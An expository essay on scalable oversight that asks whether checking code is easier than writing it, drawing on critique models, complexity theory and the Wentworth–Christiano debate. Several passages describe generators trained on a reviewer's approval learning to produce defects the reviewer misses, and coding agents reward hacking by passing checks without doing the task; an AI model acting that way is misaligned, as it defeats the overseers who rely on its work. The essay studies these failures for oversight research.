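# Is checking code and agent work easier than producing it?

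## The claim that checking is easier, and what "checking" can mean

In critique-based oversight, one AI model does a piece of work, a second model (the critic) describes specific flaws in it, and a person reads those comments and decides whether the work is acceptable. The aim is to let people judge work that they could not reliably judge alone. Code is an obvious test case because models now write a great deal of it, often for people who could not have written it themselves.

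The method depends on finding flaws in an artifact (the function, code change, proof or report under review) being easier than producing a correct one. When it is easier, a person can supervise a system that is better than they are at the task. Otherwise, the person's approval is weak evidence about the work, and training a model to win that approval may teach it the wrong thing.

### Where the premise comes from

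*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan written mostly at DeepMind, proposes training agents by reward modelling. A user judges outcomes, a model learns to predict those judgements, and an agent learns by trial and error to score well on the predictions. The user never has to show the agent how to do the task. This approach is worthwhile only if judging is easier than doing the task, and Leike and colleagues state this as their second assumption: for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior".

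They wrote "many", not "all", and made an exception for yes-or-no questions, since someone who can tell whether "yes" is right already has the answer. They thought the assumption held again if the user also asked for an explanation, because judging an explanation is typically easier than producing one. They left the meaning of "easier" open. It could mean less labour, less effort or fewer insights, or something closer to the formal notions of complexity theory.

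If the assumption is true, users can train agents on tasks that they cannot do themselves. For outcomes too technical or too large for a person to evaluate directly, Leike and colleagues proposed training one agent to help with evaluation, using its help to train a more capable agent, and repeating the process. This recursive scheme works only if helping with evaluation is a simpler task than the one being evaluated, so the assumption has to hold again in every round. They left open whether errors accumulate over the rounds. Leike later wrote, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, that his confidence in the scheme rose a lot after an early result on text summarisation, in which model-written critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unaided.

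A slide by Leike (2019) reads "Evaluation is easier than behavior". Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, called this a general principle and gave examples from outside computing. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and buyers can choose a smartphone they could never build. He granted some exceptions from cryptography. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described the idea as a common theme of scalable oversight, the field that looks for ways to use AI to help people judge AI output.

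The same slogan covers two different comparisons, because in 2018 he compared evaluating with producing, while his main example in 2023 compares confirming a bug with finding one. He said that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a code base, but that if another model points out a possible bug, it is much easier to tell whether the bug is real than it would have been to find it.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's code review system, Trębacz defined the goal of scalable oversight for code as making people's ability to verify it grow as quickly as AI's capability to produce it. This seems hardest for the people who gain most from coding agents. In survey results from *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), less experienced developers report both the highest productivity gains and the most difficulty reviewing the agents' output.

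### Four kinds of checking, worked on one function

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic at OpenAI, CriticGPT, to comment on model-written code. They illustrate it with a small security task. The specification (what the artifact is supposed to do) is two sentences of English. It asks for a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, and it forbids access to anything outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer turns on this check, here with shorter variable names:

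```python
full = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
    raise FileAccessError(...)
```

`abspath` converts the caller's input to a full path and resolves any `..` inside it. `startswith` then compares the opening characters. A competent programmer could write this in a few minutes, and it handles the most obvious inputs correctly. It allows `/safedir/report.txt` and refuses `/etc/passwd`. It also refuses `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, a well-known way to escape a directory, because `abspath` has already converted it to `/etc/passwd`.

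**Flaw-finding** is searching an artifact for at least one real defect. This function has one that is easy to miss because nothing in the code looks odd. The check lets through files from a neighbouring directory called `/safedir_old`, because its path also begins with "/safedir". To notice this, a reviewer has to think of a directory that appears in neither the request nor the code, or remember the mistake from somewhere else. The function also mishandles symbolic links, which are file-system entries that redirect to another location. A link inside `/safedir` can point anywhere, and `abspath` only rewrites the text of the path without following the link. CriticGPT's comment identifies both problems.

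**Confirming a flaw** is deciding whether a defect that someone has pointed out is real. One line of Python is enough to confirm the neighbouring-directory flaw, because `"/safedir_old/x".startswith("/safedir")` returns `True`. Someone who has never written a file-access check can follow that. Confirming the symbolic-link flaw takes longer, since the reader has to know what a symbolic link is, create one and call the function. Dismissing a false report can be harder still. A single input can expose a real defect of this kind, but no single run refutes a vague complaint that the function "mishandles relative paths", so the reader has to understand `abspath` well enough to reject it.

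**Ranking** is choosing the better of two artifacts. It is the judgement most often collected in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of applying reward modelling to chat models. The repair named in CriticGPT's comment replaces `startswith` with `commonpath`, which compares whole directory names. A reviewer who would never have suspected `startswith` may well question it after seeing both versions side by side. Leike similarly said in his 2023 talk, about a proposed experiment with deliberately flawed answers, that anyone who saw both the original and the flawed version would spot the flaw quite easily. But the better version may still be unfit for use. Like `startswith`, `commonpath` works only on text, so the repaired code still follows a symbolic link out of `/safedir`. The repair closes one of the two holes described in CriticGPT's comment, although the comment also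 mentions some "more robust method" as an alternative.

**Certifying** is concluding, with good reason, that an artifact has no serious defect. A third version resolves all links with `realpath` before applying `commonpath`, which fixes both flaws on the list. To certify it, a reviewer has to make a claim about every path that a caller could pass and every state of the file system, including states that change while the code runs. An attacker who can write to `/safedir` might replace an ordinary file with a link after the code checks the path but before it opens the file. Whether that matters depends on who can write to the directory, which the request doesn't specify. It also doesn't specify whether a link that an administrator put there on purpose should work. So the reviewer has to decide what the specification means, and needs roughly as much knowledge of file systems as someone writing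 a sound version from scratch. Arguably the reviewer needs more, because an author can pick a cautious design, such as accepting only names from a fixed list, while the reviewer has to reason about whatever design the author picked.

For this function, confirming the neighbouring-directory flaw is much easier than writing the code, but certifying a repair is at least as hard as writing a sound version. The difficulty of finding the flaw unaided is between the two and depends mostly on whether the reviewer has seen it before.

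When a critic points out flaws, a person can confirm them instead of finding them. This saves effort, but it doesn't let the person certify that the work has no flaws, because the critic may have missed some. Leike conceded in 2023 that when a model finds a bug in a code base, you can verify the bug, but "you might not find all the problems". He assumed an assistant that was perfect at finding bugs when he described evaluating the whole code base as easier than writing it.

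### What "easier" measures

Researchers use the term "generation–verification gap" for how much better a given person or model is at judging solutions than at producing them, or how much less effort judging takes. Performance and effort are separate measures of the gap, and there are others.

Informal versions of the claim are mostly about time. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* collects examples that range from sudoku, which is slow to solve and trivial to check, to essays, where checking every statement may take longer than the writing did. Wei writes that engineers need years to build a site like Instagram, while any layperson can quickly verify that it works, but that for some data-processing programs, following someone else's code takes just as long as writing one's own. The Instagram example seems to overstate how easy checking is, because seeing that photos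 load doesn't establish that private messages stay private.

Wei also points out that people can make checking easier relative to producing by doing some of the work in advance. Someone who already has good test cases can check a submitted program in moments. This makes checking easier overall for a site that grades thousands of submissions to the same exercise, because it reuses the tests. But when a team writes tests for only one program, writing them is part of the work of checking, and it can take more effort than writing the program.

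The essay's "verifier's law" states that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If that is right, AI's best-known successes come disproportionately from tasks that are easy to check, so they are a biased sample for judging whether checking is easier than producing.

For models, the most convenient measure is tokens, the units of text they read and write, which largely determine their running cost. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI's reviewer caught a large share of known serious defects using a small fraction of the tokens that the generator (the model that wrote the code) had used. This result concerns finding flaws, and the test set contained only defects that people had already identified, so it could not show what both they and the reviewer had missed. Recall, the share of real defects that the reviewer reports, also fell faster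 at small budgets on model-written code than on human-written code.

The measures can disagree within a single experiment. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) includes runs in which two models worked through 500 real software issues, with and without judging each of their own steps.

| | MiniMax-M2.7, no checking | MiniMax-M2.7, every step | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no checking | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
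| Issues resolved | 75.47% | 75.27% | 72.60% | 72.67% |
| Relative cost | 1.00 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 3.99 |
| Average steps taken | 46.38 | 38.51 | 41.64 | 33.56 |

Checking every step shortened the work by about eight steps per issue, but it made the work cost three to four times as much and did not change the success rate. Checking only selected steps raised the success rate and cost much less than checking them all.

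The 2018 argument was that people could supervise tasks beyond their own ability, so the relevant measure is skill. Checking can take little time and still require a lot of skill. An expert might certify the file-access function in an hour, while a beginner might fail even with a month to spend. The contractors whom McAleese and colleagues hired had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each answer, but they still sometimes lacked the domain knowledge that a task required.

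None of these numbers means much without an error rate. A reviewer who approves everything is fast, cheap and needs no skill, and is guilty of false acceptance (passing a defective artifact) whenever there is a defect to miss. False alarms, reports of defects that are not there, have a price too. Trębacz and colleagues combine these costs in a rule for when an automatic reviewer should show a finding to a person. Let $p$ be the probability that the finding is correct, $S$ the cost that a correct finding saves, $V$ the cost of having a person verify it, and $F$ the damage from a false alarm. The expected benefit is

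$$pS - V - (1-p)F,$$

which is positive only if $p > (V+F)/(S+F)$. Suppose $S$ is 10 and $F$ is 1. If verifying a finding costs 1, the reviewer is worth listening to once more than about 18% of its findings are correct. If verifying costs 5, the figure rises to about 55%. Once $V$ reaches $S$, no finding is worth showing, however accurate the critic is. The usefulness of critics therefore depends heavily on confirmation being cheap.

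### Honest errors and errors that training selects

The mistake in the file-access function is an ordinary one that human programmers also make. Checking gets harder when the generator learns from the verdicts of the verifier, the person, model or test suite that accepts or rejects its work.

For example, suppose 50 of 100 functions are defective, and a reviewer catches 90% of the defective ones and passes all the sound ones. Then 55 functions get through and five of them are bad, which many teams could live with. If the generator is then trained on the reviewer's approval, it gets full reward for defective functions that the reviewer misses and none for those the reviewer catches. If training leads it to make only defects that the reviewer misses, all 50 bad functions get through, even though the reviewer is as skilled as before. A reviewer who has learned to look for `startswith` might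 end up with functions that use `realpath` and have the timing problem. This can happen without the generator intending to deceive.

Leike and colleagues already considered gaming of the reward model possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling. They reproduced a result from Atari games in which an agent trained against a fixed reward model kept gaining in predicted score while its real score collapsed. In coding, the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes ordinary false acceptances, which come from gaps in the tests, from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the check without doing the task. For instance, the agent may fetch the known fix from the internet. An error rate measured on honest mistakes may be a poor guide to how often reward hacking succeeds.

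### Where people disagree

Leike thinks checking is easier than producing in most domains, including alignment research. Paul Christiano, another researcher whose ideas shaped scalable oversight, also thinks checking is usually easier. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, alignment researcher John Wentworth attributes to Christiano the stronger belief that verifying solutions is generally easy, which would make delegating work viable "in some deep, general sense". Wentworth himself thinks checking is not easier in general. Wei finds an asymmetry nearly everywhere, but its size and even its direction vary by task. The Qwen Team holds that reliable verification is now the harder problem for today's coding agents, a reversal of the old intuition.

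Some of this disagreement comes from comparing checking with different things. Leike and colleagues compare evaluation with producing the *correct* behaviour, while the Qwen Team compares it with producing a complex *candidate* solution. Both claims can be true of the file-access function, since a model can write a plausible version with little effort, but writing one that stays secure against links and timing attacks takes real work.

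## What complexity theory says about checking without help

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. People who believe that checking is easier than producing often cite its conjecture that P is not equal to NP, which describes a gap between solving and checking only for problems whose solutions are easy to check. Confirming a bug is often easy, but certifying that a program is correct generally isn't.

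### P, NP and what the conjecture covers

Sudoku, one of Wei's examples, shows the gap. To check a completed 9×9 grid, you make sure that each of its 27 groups of cells (nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes) contains the digits 1 to 9, and that the grid matches the digits printed in the puzzle. Solving takes longer. If the puzzle has 30 printed digits, there are $9^{51}$ ways to fill the 51 blanks, or about $5 \times 10^{48}$. Good solvers rule out nearly all of these without trying them, but nobody knows a method that stays fast on every puzzle as the grid grows.

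Complexity theorists study grids of every size, with $n^2$ rows, $n^2$ columns and $n^2$ symbols. They call an algorithm fast if the number of steps it takes is at most some polynomial in the length of the input, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a fast algorithm can check. "Does this puzzle have a solution?" is in NP because a completed grid proves the answer is yes, and checking its rows, columns and boxes takes about $3n^4$ cell reads.

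Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker that can solve the problem quickly doesn't need any evidence. If P is not NP, at least one problem in NP has no fast algorithm. Sudoku, generalized to grids of any size, is NP-complete, which means a fast algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, so it would have no fast algorithm either.

Most computer scientists believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. Even if it is true, many problems in NP are easy to solve as well as to check, such as whether a road map contains a route between two towns. Even for sudoku, the conjecture would mean that every fast algorithm fails on some puzzles, but typical puzzles could still be easy, and a laptop solves ordinary 9×9 puzzles almost instantly.

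The conjecture that P is not NP also doesn't cover every well-known case of a large gap between finding an answer and checking it. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1000-digit primes and asking someone else to recover them from the product. An answer is practically impossible to find but takes a split second to check, which keeps much internet encryption secure. But factoring is probably not NP-complete, so it could turn out to be easy even if P is not NP.

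The conjecture's biggest limitation is that it concerns only problems in NP, roughly those whose solutions are easy to verify. John Wentworth made this objection in a 2022 post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. The conjecture implies only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". Citing it to show that checking is easier in general assumes the point in dispute. To apply it to code, you would first have to show that checking code is easy.

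### One input against all inputs

Binary search shows why checking code may not be easy. It is the standard way to look something up in a sorted list, and it repeatedly computes the midpoint between positions `lo` and `hi`. The obvious Java code is `(lo + hi) / 2`. Java's ordinary whole numbers stop at 2,147,483,647, and a sum above that wraps round to a negative number. If both positions are 2,000,000,000, the code returns −147,483,648 instead of 2,000,000,000. Anyone can confirm this bug by running one line of code.

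Now suppose someone claims a midpoint function has no bug. There are about $2^{61}$ pairs of non-negative positions with `lo` no greater than `hi`. A computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 73 years to try them all.

Writing out the two claims makes the difference clear. Let $p$ be the program and $i$ any allowed input, and let $S(i, o)$ mean that the specification accepts output $o$ for input $i$. The claim that the program has a bug is

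$$\exists i \; \neg S(i, p(i)),$$

which means that there is at least one input on which the output is wrong. The claim that the program is correct is

$$\forall i \; S(i, p(i)),$$

which means that the output is right on every input. One example is enough to establish the bug, but no single example can establish correctness.

Suppose that inputs have a maximum length, the program always stops reasonably soon, and there is a fast way to tell whether an output is acceptable. Then "does this program have a bug?" is in NP, because a failing input is quick to check. "Is this program correct?" is the same question with the answers swapped, so it is in coNP, the class of problems where every "no" has evidence that is quick to check. Most theorists also believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are, some correct programs have no short, quickly checkable proof of correctness, whatever kind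 of proof one allows.

A commenter on Wentworth's post applied this distinction to plans an AI might propose. Seeing a plan doesn't make it easy to verify that it contains no hidden message, even when it contains none. The commenter called this question "more co-NPish than NP-ish".

A version of the same asymmetry appears in security. Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, reproduces Cormac Herley's argument that observation can show a system to be insecure but can never show an arbitrary system to be secure. Herley concludes that a successful attack can refute the claim that a set of defences is sufficient, but nothing can refute the claim that a particular defence is necessary, so people keep adding defences and have no evidence that would justify removing one. Stanford researchers including Clark Barrett and Sanmi Koyejo describe the same problem in testing. They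 argue in *ai coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* that a finite set of tests cannot distinguish correct code from code that is merely plausible.

Producing a correct program involves both quantifiers, because the author has to find

$$\text{a program } p \text{ such that } \forall i \; S(i, p(i)).$$

A sudoku solver looks for a grid that passes a quick check, while a programmer looks for a program that passes a check covering every input. Deciding whether some program of limited length meets an arbitrary specification is at least as hard, in the worst case, as certifying one given program, and theorists suspect it is harder. This partly supports the premise that checking is easier than producing. But the comparison covers all possible specifications, including very strange ones. For a particular specification, the programmer still has the advantage of choosing a design that is easy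 to reason about, as with the file-access function.

### Finding a bug is also a search

Even if Leike is right that a reported bug is easier to judge than to discover, somebody still has to discover it.

Suppose a program accepts completed sudoku grids and handles every grid correctly, except that it deletes a file if the grid solves one particular very large puzzle. Finding an input that triggers the bug requires solving the puzzle. Since sudoku is NP-complete, a method that quickly found a failing input in every buggy program would also solve every problem in NP quickly. So if P is not NP, no such method exists, even when inputs have a maximum length. People cite the conjecture that P is not NP to argue that oversight is feasible, but it also implies that finding flaws is hard in the worst case.

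Whoever writes this program can fill in a grid first and then erase cells to make the puzzle, so they know a solution without having to search for one. Even if P differs from NP, puzzles made this way may not be hard to solve. But cryptography relies on the stronger assumption that some problems are easy to create with a known answer and hard for anyone else to solve, and they could use one of those instead.

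Unlike a tester, a reviewer who reads the code can notice a branch that deletes a file, ask why it is there and reject the program without finding what triggers it. The theory doesn't rule this out, because it concerns methods that must work on every program, including those in which the harmful step looks like part of the normal work.

A model critic can take this search over from the person, but that doesn't make the search any easier.

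### Programs without limits

For programs in general, which have no fixed limit on their inputs or running time, certifying can be impossible rather than just slow. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, restates Rice's theorem, which covers properties that some programs have and others lack, and that depend only on what a program outputs for each input. Every such property is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can tell correctly, for every program, whether the program has it. The theorem doesn't cover a program's length, which an algorithm can easily measure, because length isn't a property of the program's behaviour.

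The proof shows that such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide for any program whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that. Suppose a tool could decide whether any given program returns 0 on every input. To find out whether some program $Q$ halts, you could write a new program that ignores its input, runs $Q$ and then returns 0. The new program returns 0 on every input exactly when $Q$ halts, so the tool would also decide whether $Q$ halts.

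Even confirming a bug can be difficult when there is no limit on a program's running time. If a critic reports that a program gives a wrong answer on some input, you can check by running the program on that input. But running it can't confirm a report that it never stops, because a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow. You need a proof that it never stops, and for some programs nobody has one.

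The theorem rules out a method that works on every program, so any real verifier must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. Some programs are still easy to check. For example, a program with no loops or recursion always halts.

### When producing is the easier job

Wentworth's post uses halting as a case in which generating is easier than verifying, since writing a program that halts is trivial but verifying that a given program halts is impossible in general.

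A commenter suggested semiprimes, numbers with exactly two prime factors, as a better example. You can make one by multiplying two primes, but nobody knows how to recognise a large one without factoring it. Another commenter proposed running a large prime through a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way nobody knows how to reverse. Producing the scrambled prime is easy, but someone who sees only the result would have great difficulty telling whether it came from a prime.

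Cook uses the arithmetic of semiprimes to illustrate the opposite asymmetry. Cook's task is to find the two prime factors of a given number, which is much harder than checking them, whereas the commenter's task is to produce a number with two prime factors, which is much easier than checking that a given number has them. If the two primes come with the number, the checker can quickly test that both are prime and multiply them. Without the primes, the checker has to reconstruct information that the generator had and left out. Code often comes without this kind of information, since a program doesn't normally include the reasons its author thought it was correct.

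One objection in the thread was that these examples change the meaning of "generate". In sudoku, the solver gets a puzzle and must solve it. In the halting and semiprime examples, the generator may produce anything with a certain property, which is typically much easier. This is a fair criticism of the examples as a reply to P and NP. But commissioned programming resembles both cases, because the client fixes the specification and the author chooses among the many programs that might meet it.

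### Wentworth and Christiano

Wentworth's post was short, and most of the substance is in his argument with Paul Christiano in the comments.

Christiano replied that people get the intuition from everyday experience rather than from complexity theory. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. He thought these cases mattered for delegating work to AI because they come up wherever people want to delegate work.

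He also thought the halting example depended on borderline cases. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, making one is easy, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and a precise definition of "tall". In practice, you would ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and halts only if it finds one. The client can ask for a different program without settling whether the axioms are consistent.

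Wentworth answered that borderline cases were only part of the problem. In his view, verification is hard because the verifier has to work for any input, which matters most when there is an adversary, possibly an implicit one. Asking for another attempt doesn't help much against a generator searching for cases that fool both the verifier and the person using it.

He also questioned the everyday examples, because people outsource the problems that are easiest to check, and experience with outsourced work therefore makes checking look easier than it is. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers aren't expected to catch everything. He expected that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review if missing a problem meant a death sentence.

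Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either. He granted that investigators catch far from all fraud, but thought that a meaningful chance of getting caught was "just what we need for AI delegation". He also conceded that it is much harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure, even when it is, than to write secure software. He attributed this almost entirely to the attacker being able to hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to look everywhere.

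But he argued that the same idea applies again. Telling whether code has a security problem is extremely hard, but verifying a *correct* claim that it has one is quite easy. He thought this was the comparison that mattered, since people will have AI systems to help them oversee other AI systems. He asked for a counterexample, software with a vulnerability that is hard to verify even after someone has pointed it out.

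Christiano answered Rice's theorem in a similar way. Someone who wants a program that halts will write one that obviously halts, and a client can send back any program that doesn't. A dishonest author might hide a trick in a program that seems to obviously halt. Christiano strongly expected that somebody could then point out the trick, and that he would no longer think the program obviously halts.

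Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice counterexamples if there were any, and that even one put in front of them would be hard to verify. Having seen few is therefore very weak evidence that they are rare. He suggested looking at obfuscated code contests and jury trials. He considered jury trials so unreliable that jurors must sometimes fail to recognise a flaw even after a lawyer has pointed it out. Another commenter doubted the jury example because jurors might misunderstand the legal criteria or choose to ignore them.

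In his last reply, Christiano argued that the question was more testable than that. Researchers can look for problems that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise, and for problems that only experts can recognise. In software, they can also settle disputes by experiment, since someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can demonstrate it by attacking the system. He had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out.

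Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about confirming flaws in code. A working attack is strong evidence even for someone who can't follow the explanation, and juries have nothing comparable. But his argument depends on the critic finding the flaw. The contest entries show how quickly people recognise an attack once they're told where it is, not that critics will find it. A third participant in the thread raised this difficulty. If an AI keeps pointing out problems and people keep fixing them, they never have reason to trust that none remain.

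Sending work back helps with certifying, because the generator must then produce something that a person can understand. But a strict reviewer also rejects some correct programs, perhaps including the fastest or most capable ones. Some designers of real systems accept this tradeoff. Another commenter pointed out that most websites don't let users submit raw HTML, the language of web pages, and accept a simpler format instead, because it is hard to verify that a given piece of HTML is harmless. The strategy still depends on code that looks obviously correct being correct, and a generator trained against the reviewer's judgement may learn to make code look that way even when it is wrong.

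### Checking by solving the problem again

A commenter objected, more technically, that if you fix a problem and allow any valid kind of proof, verifying can never be harder than generating. Suppose that algorithm $A$ finds a proof whenever one exists and otherwise reports that there is none. Now define a new kind of proof that is blank. To verify it, you run $A$ and accept if $A$ finds a proof of the old kind. This procedure is valid and takes no more work than generating a proof did. This is why every problem in P is also in NP. The interesting claim, according to the commenter, is that for some problems verifying is feasible and generating isn't.

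The argument is correct, but it helps little with oversight. The verifier saves no effort, because they check the work by doing it again. They must also be able to run $A$, so they need all the generator's ability, which defeats the purpose of scalable oversight.

"Generating" here also means finding a proof about a given case. The person who writes a halting program in Wentworth's example never has to prove anything. Another commenter thought this was the flaw in the example. In complexity theory, verifying means checking a proof, so the generator should have supplied one, and the verifier could send back any program whose proof was too hard to follow. This restores the link with NP, but the easy task is then checking a program together with a proof, rather than the program alone.

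Cousot and colleagues set out to formalise a related common belief, that program analysis is harder than program verification. In their terms, an analyser takes a program and produces a statement about it, such as "the output is always between 1 and 5". A verifier takes a program and a proposed statement and returns either "true" or "don't know". Both must be sound, meaning that the analyser never produces a false statement and the verifier never returns "true" for one.

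They show that anyone who has an analyser can build an equally powerful verifier from it. You run the analyser and check whether its statement implies the proposed one. You can also build an analyser from a verifier if the list of allowed statements is finite and the verifier behaves sensibly, for instance by accepting everything that follows from what it has already accepted. You try every statement and keep the strongest one that passes. In that case the two tasks can achieve the same results, but they may not take the same effort, since the list could be extremely long.

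With infinitely many statements, the conversion can fail. Their example uses statements of the form "on input 0, this program stops within $n$ steps", one for every number $n$, plus an empty statement that is true of every program. Verifying one of these is easy, since you can run the program for $n$ steps and see whether it has stopped. An equally powerful analyser would have to report the exact number of steps for every program that stops, and the empty statement for every program that doesn't. It would solve the halting problem, so it can't exist.

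This proves that checking a supplied claim can be strictly easier than coming up with it, but in their model the claim is a statement about an existing program, not a new program. They also prove a version of Rice's theorem for verifiers. Apart from trivial cases, no sound and sensible verifier can recognise every true statement about a program's behaviour, so it must answer "don't know" to some of them. Christiano's client, who sends back whatever isn't plainly correct, is in effect a verifier of this kind.

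### Ordinary code

All of these results concern the worst case, and programmers don't usually write worst-case programs. The midpoint bug, for example, has a well-known fix, `lo + (hi - lo) / 2`. Testing the fix on all $2^{61}$ pairs of positions would still take 73 years, but the program's structure is simple enough that a short argument covers every pair. Since `lo` is at least zero and no greater than `hi`, `hi - lo` can't exceed `hi`, and adding half of it to `lo` can't exceed `hi` either. So the sum never gets too large, and a line of algebra shows that the answer is the midpoint.

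Rice's theorem rules out a universal method for proving programs correct, but a team that wants to prove one program correct doesn't need one. In a discussion of *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant agreed that some proofs are impossible but thought people could still prove that software has many or even all of the security properties they want.

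Complexity theory describes how the number of steps grows as inputs get longer, not how many hours a reviewer needs for a 200-line change. A problem in P can still take too long to solve in practice, and automatic solvers routinely handle large instances of NP-complete problems that come from real hardware and software. The theory also applies only once someone has stated exactly which outputs are acceptable. The question "Is this website pleasant to use?" isn't in NP or coNP, because nobody has defined it mathematically.

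We can't learn from complexity theory how often ordinary code is hard to check. The frequency depends on how people and models write code, so researchers have to measure it. Worst-case results matter more when the generator has a reason to seek out hard cases. An attacker has such a reason, and so does a model that was rewarded in training for getting past its reviewer.

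## Checking with help: certificates, interactive proofs and debate

A reviewer who gets only a program and its specification may have to search a huge space of inputs for one that makes the program fail. Using random numbers, asking the author for evidence or listening to a critic can greatly reduce that search. Theorists have proved how much each kind of help can do for a weak verifier, but their proofs rely on assumptions that code only partly meets.

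### Checking an answer with random numbers

Matrix multiplication is easier to check than to do, even when nobody supplies a proof. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the textbook method takes $n^3$ multiplications of single numbers. Suppose a program has to multiply

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 6\\ 7 & 8\end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{and returns}\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}19 & 22\\ 43 & 51\end{pmatrix}.$$

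The bottom-right entry should be 50. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that can catch this error without computing $AB$. The checker picks a column $r$ of random zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $r$ is $(0,1)$, then $Br$ is $(6,8)$ and $A(Br)$ is $(22,50)$, but $Cr$ is $(22,51)$, so $C$ must be wrong. If $r$ is $(1,0)$, both products are $(19,43)$, so the test misses the error. Of the four possible columns, only $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ expose the error.

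One round misses an error with probability at most one half, whatever the size of the matrices. If $C$ is wrong, then $D = AB - C$ has some nonzero entry $d_{ij}$. Entry $i$ of $Dr$ equals $d_{ij}r_j$ plus terms that don't involve $r_j$. Whatever the sum of those terms, at most one of the two values of $r_j$ can make the entry zero. A wrong product passes $k$ independent rounds with probability at most $2^{-k}$, and a correct product always passes.

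Each round multiplies a matrix by a column three times, which takes about $3n^2$ multiplications. For 1000 × 1000 matrices, twenty rounds take 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the textbook method. A wrong answer has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing all twenty rounds.

This bound holds even if an adversary chose $C$, as long as the adversary couldn't predict $r$. A checker that always used $(1,0)$ would miss any error in the second column, and a generator trained against it could learn to put its errors there. The test also depends on matrix algebra, which makes any wrong product fail for at least half of the random columns. An ordinary program may fail on only one input in billions, and then random inputs almost never expose the bug.

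### Program checkers and certificates

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalized this kind of test into the program checker. A program checker decides whether a program's answer on one input is right, and it may run the program on other inputs to find out. It must accept the answer if the program is correct on every input, and it must almost always reject a wrong answer.

For example, suppose a program claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the nodes turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the networks differ, a correct program answers correctly every time. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one the checker picked, so the program is right only half the time, and twenty rounds will almost certainly expose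 the false claim.

Blum and Kannan mainly wanted to check programs in their standard form. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, argue for changing the program so that it returns a certificate with every output, which is extra evidence that makes the output quick to check. One of their examples is the greatest common divisor. Suppose a program reports that the largest number dividing both 1071 and 462 is 21. You can easily confirm that 21 divides both, but not that no larger number does. A certifying program also returns the numbers −3 and 7, because

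$$21 = -3 \times 1071 + 7 \times 462.$$

Any number that divides both 1071 and 462 must also divide −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462, which equals 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. You can check this claim about every possible divisor with one line of arithmetic, without knowing how the program found −3 and 7 or why such numbers always exist.

Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted this approach after a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. In 1991 they added a program that checks whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines. The method was well known to be correct, and the implementation had passed tests on a small number of networks. In 1993 a researcher sent them a drawing, without crossings, of a network that the program had reported as impossible to draw that way. They took some days to find the bug. They then changed the program to return a certificate with each answer. For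 "yes" the certificate is a layout, and for "no" it is a part of the network that has one of two basic shapes known to be impossible to draw without crossings. The first version with certificates was much slower on large networks, and a fast one took more time to develop.

With certificates, the user checks each output as it arrives instead of having to show that the program is right on every input. A bug does no harm until it affects an output, which the checker then rejects. But this leaves the user without an answer, which is a serious problem if the program is steering something. McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms. They prove that any deterministic program can in principle be given certificates of a weak kind with little extra computation, if someone already has a formal proof that the program is correct. They write that finding natural certificates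 is still an art. All of their examples have exact definitions of a correct output.

### Questioning a prover

The network check is also an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The prover should be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, but should almost always fail to convince it of a false one, whatever answers it gives.

Adi Shamir proved that a fast verifier can check anything a computer could work out with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation would take exponentially long. The class of such problems, PSPACE, contains both NP and coNP. So if a program's inputs and running time are bounded, a prover could convince a client that no input makes it fail, even if no short written proof exists.

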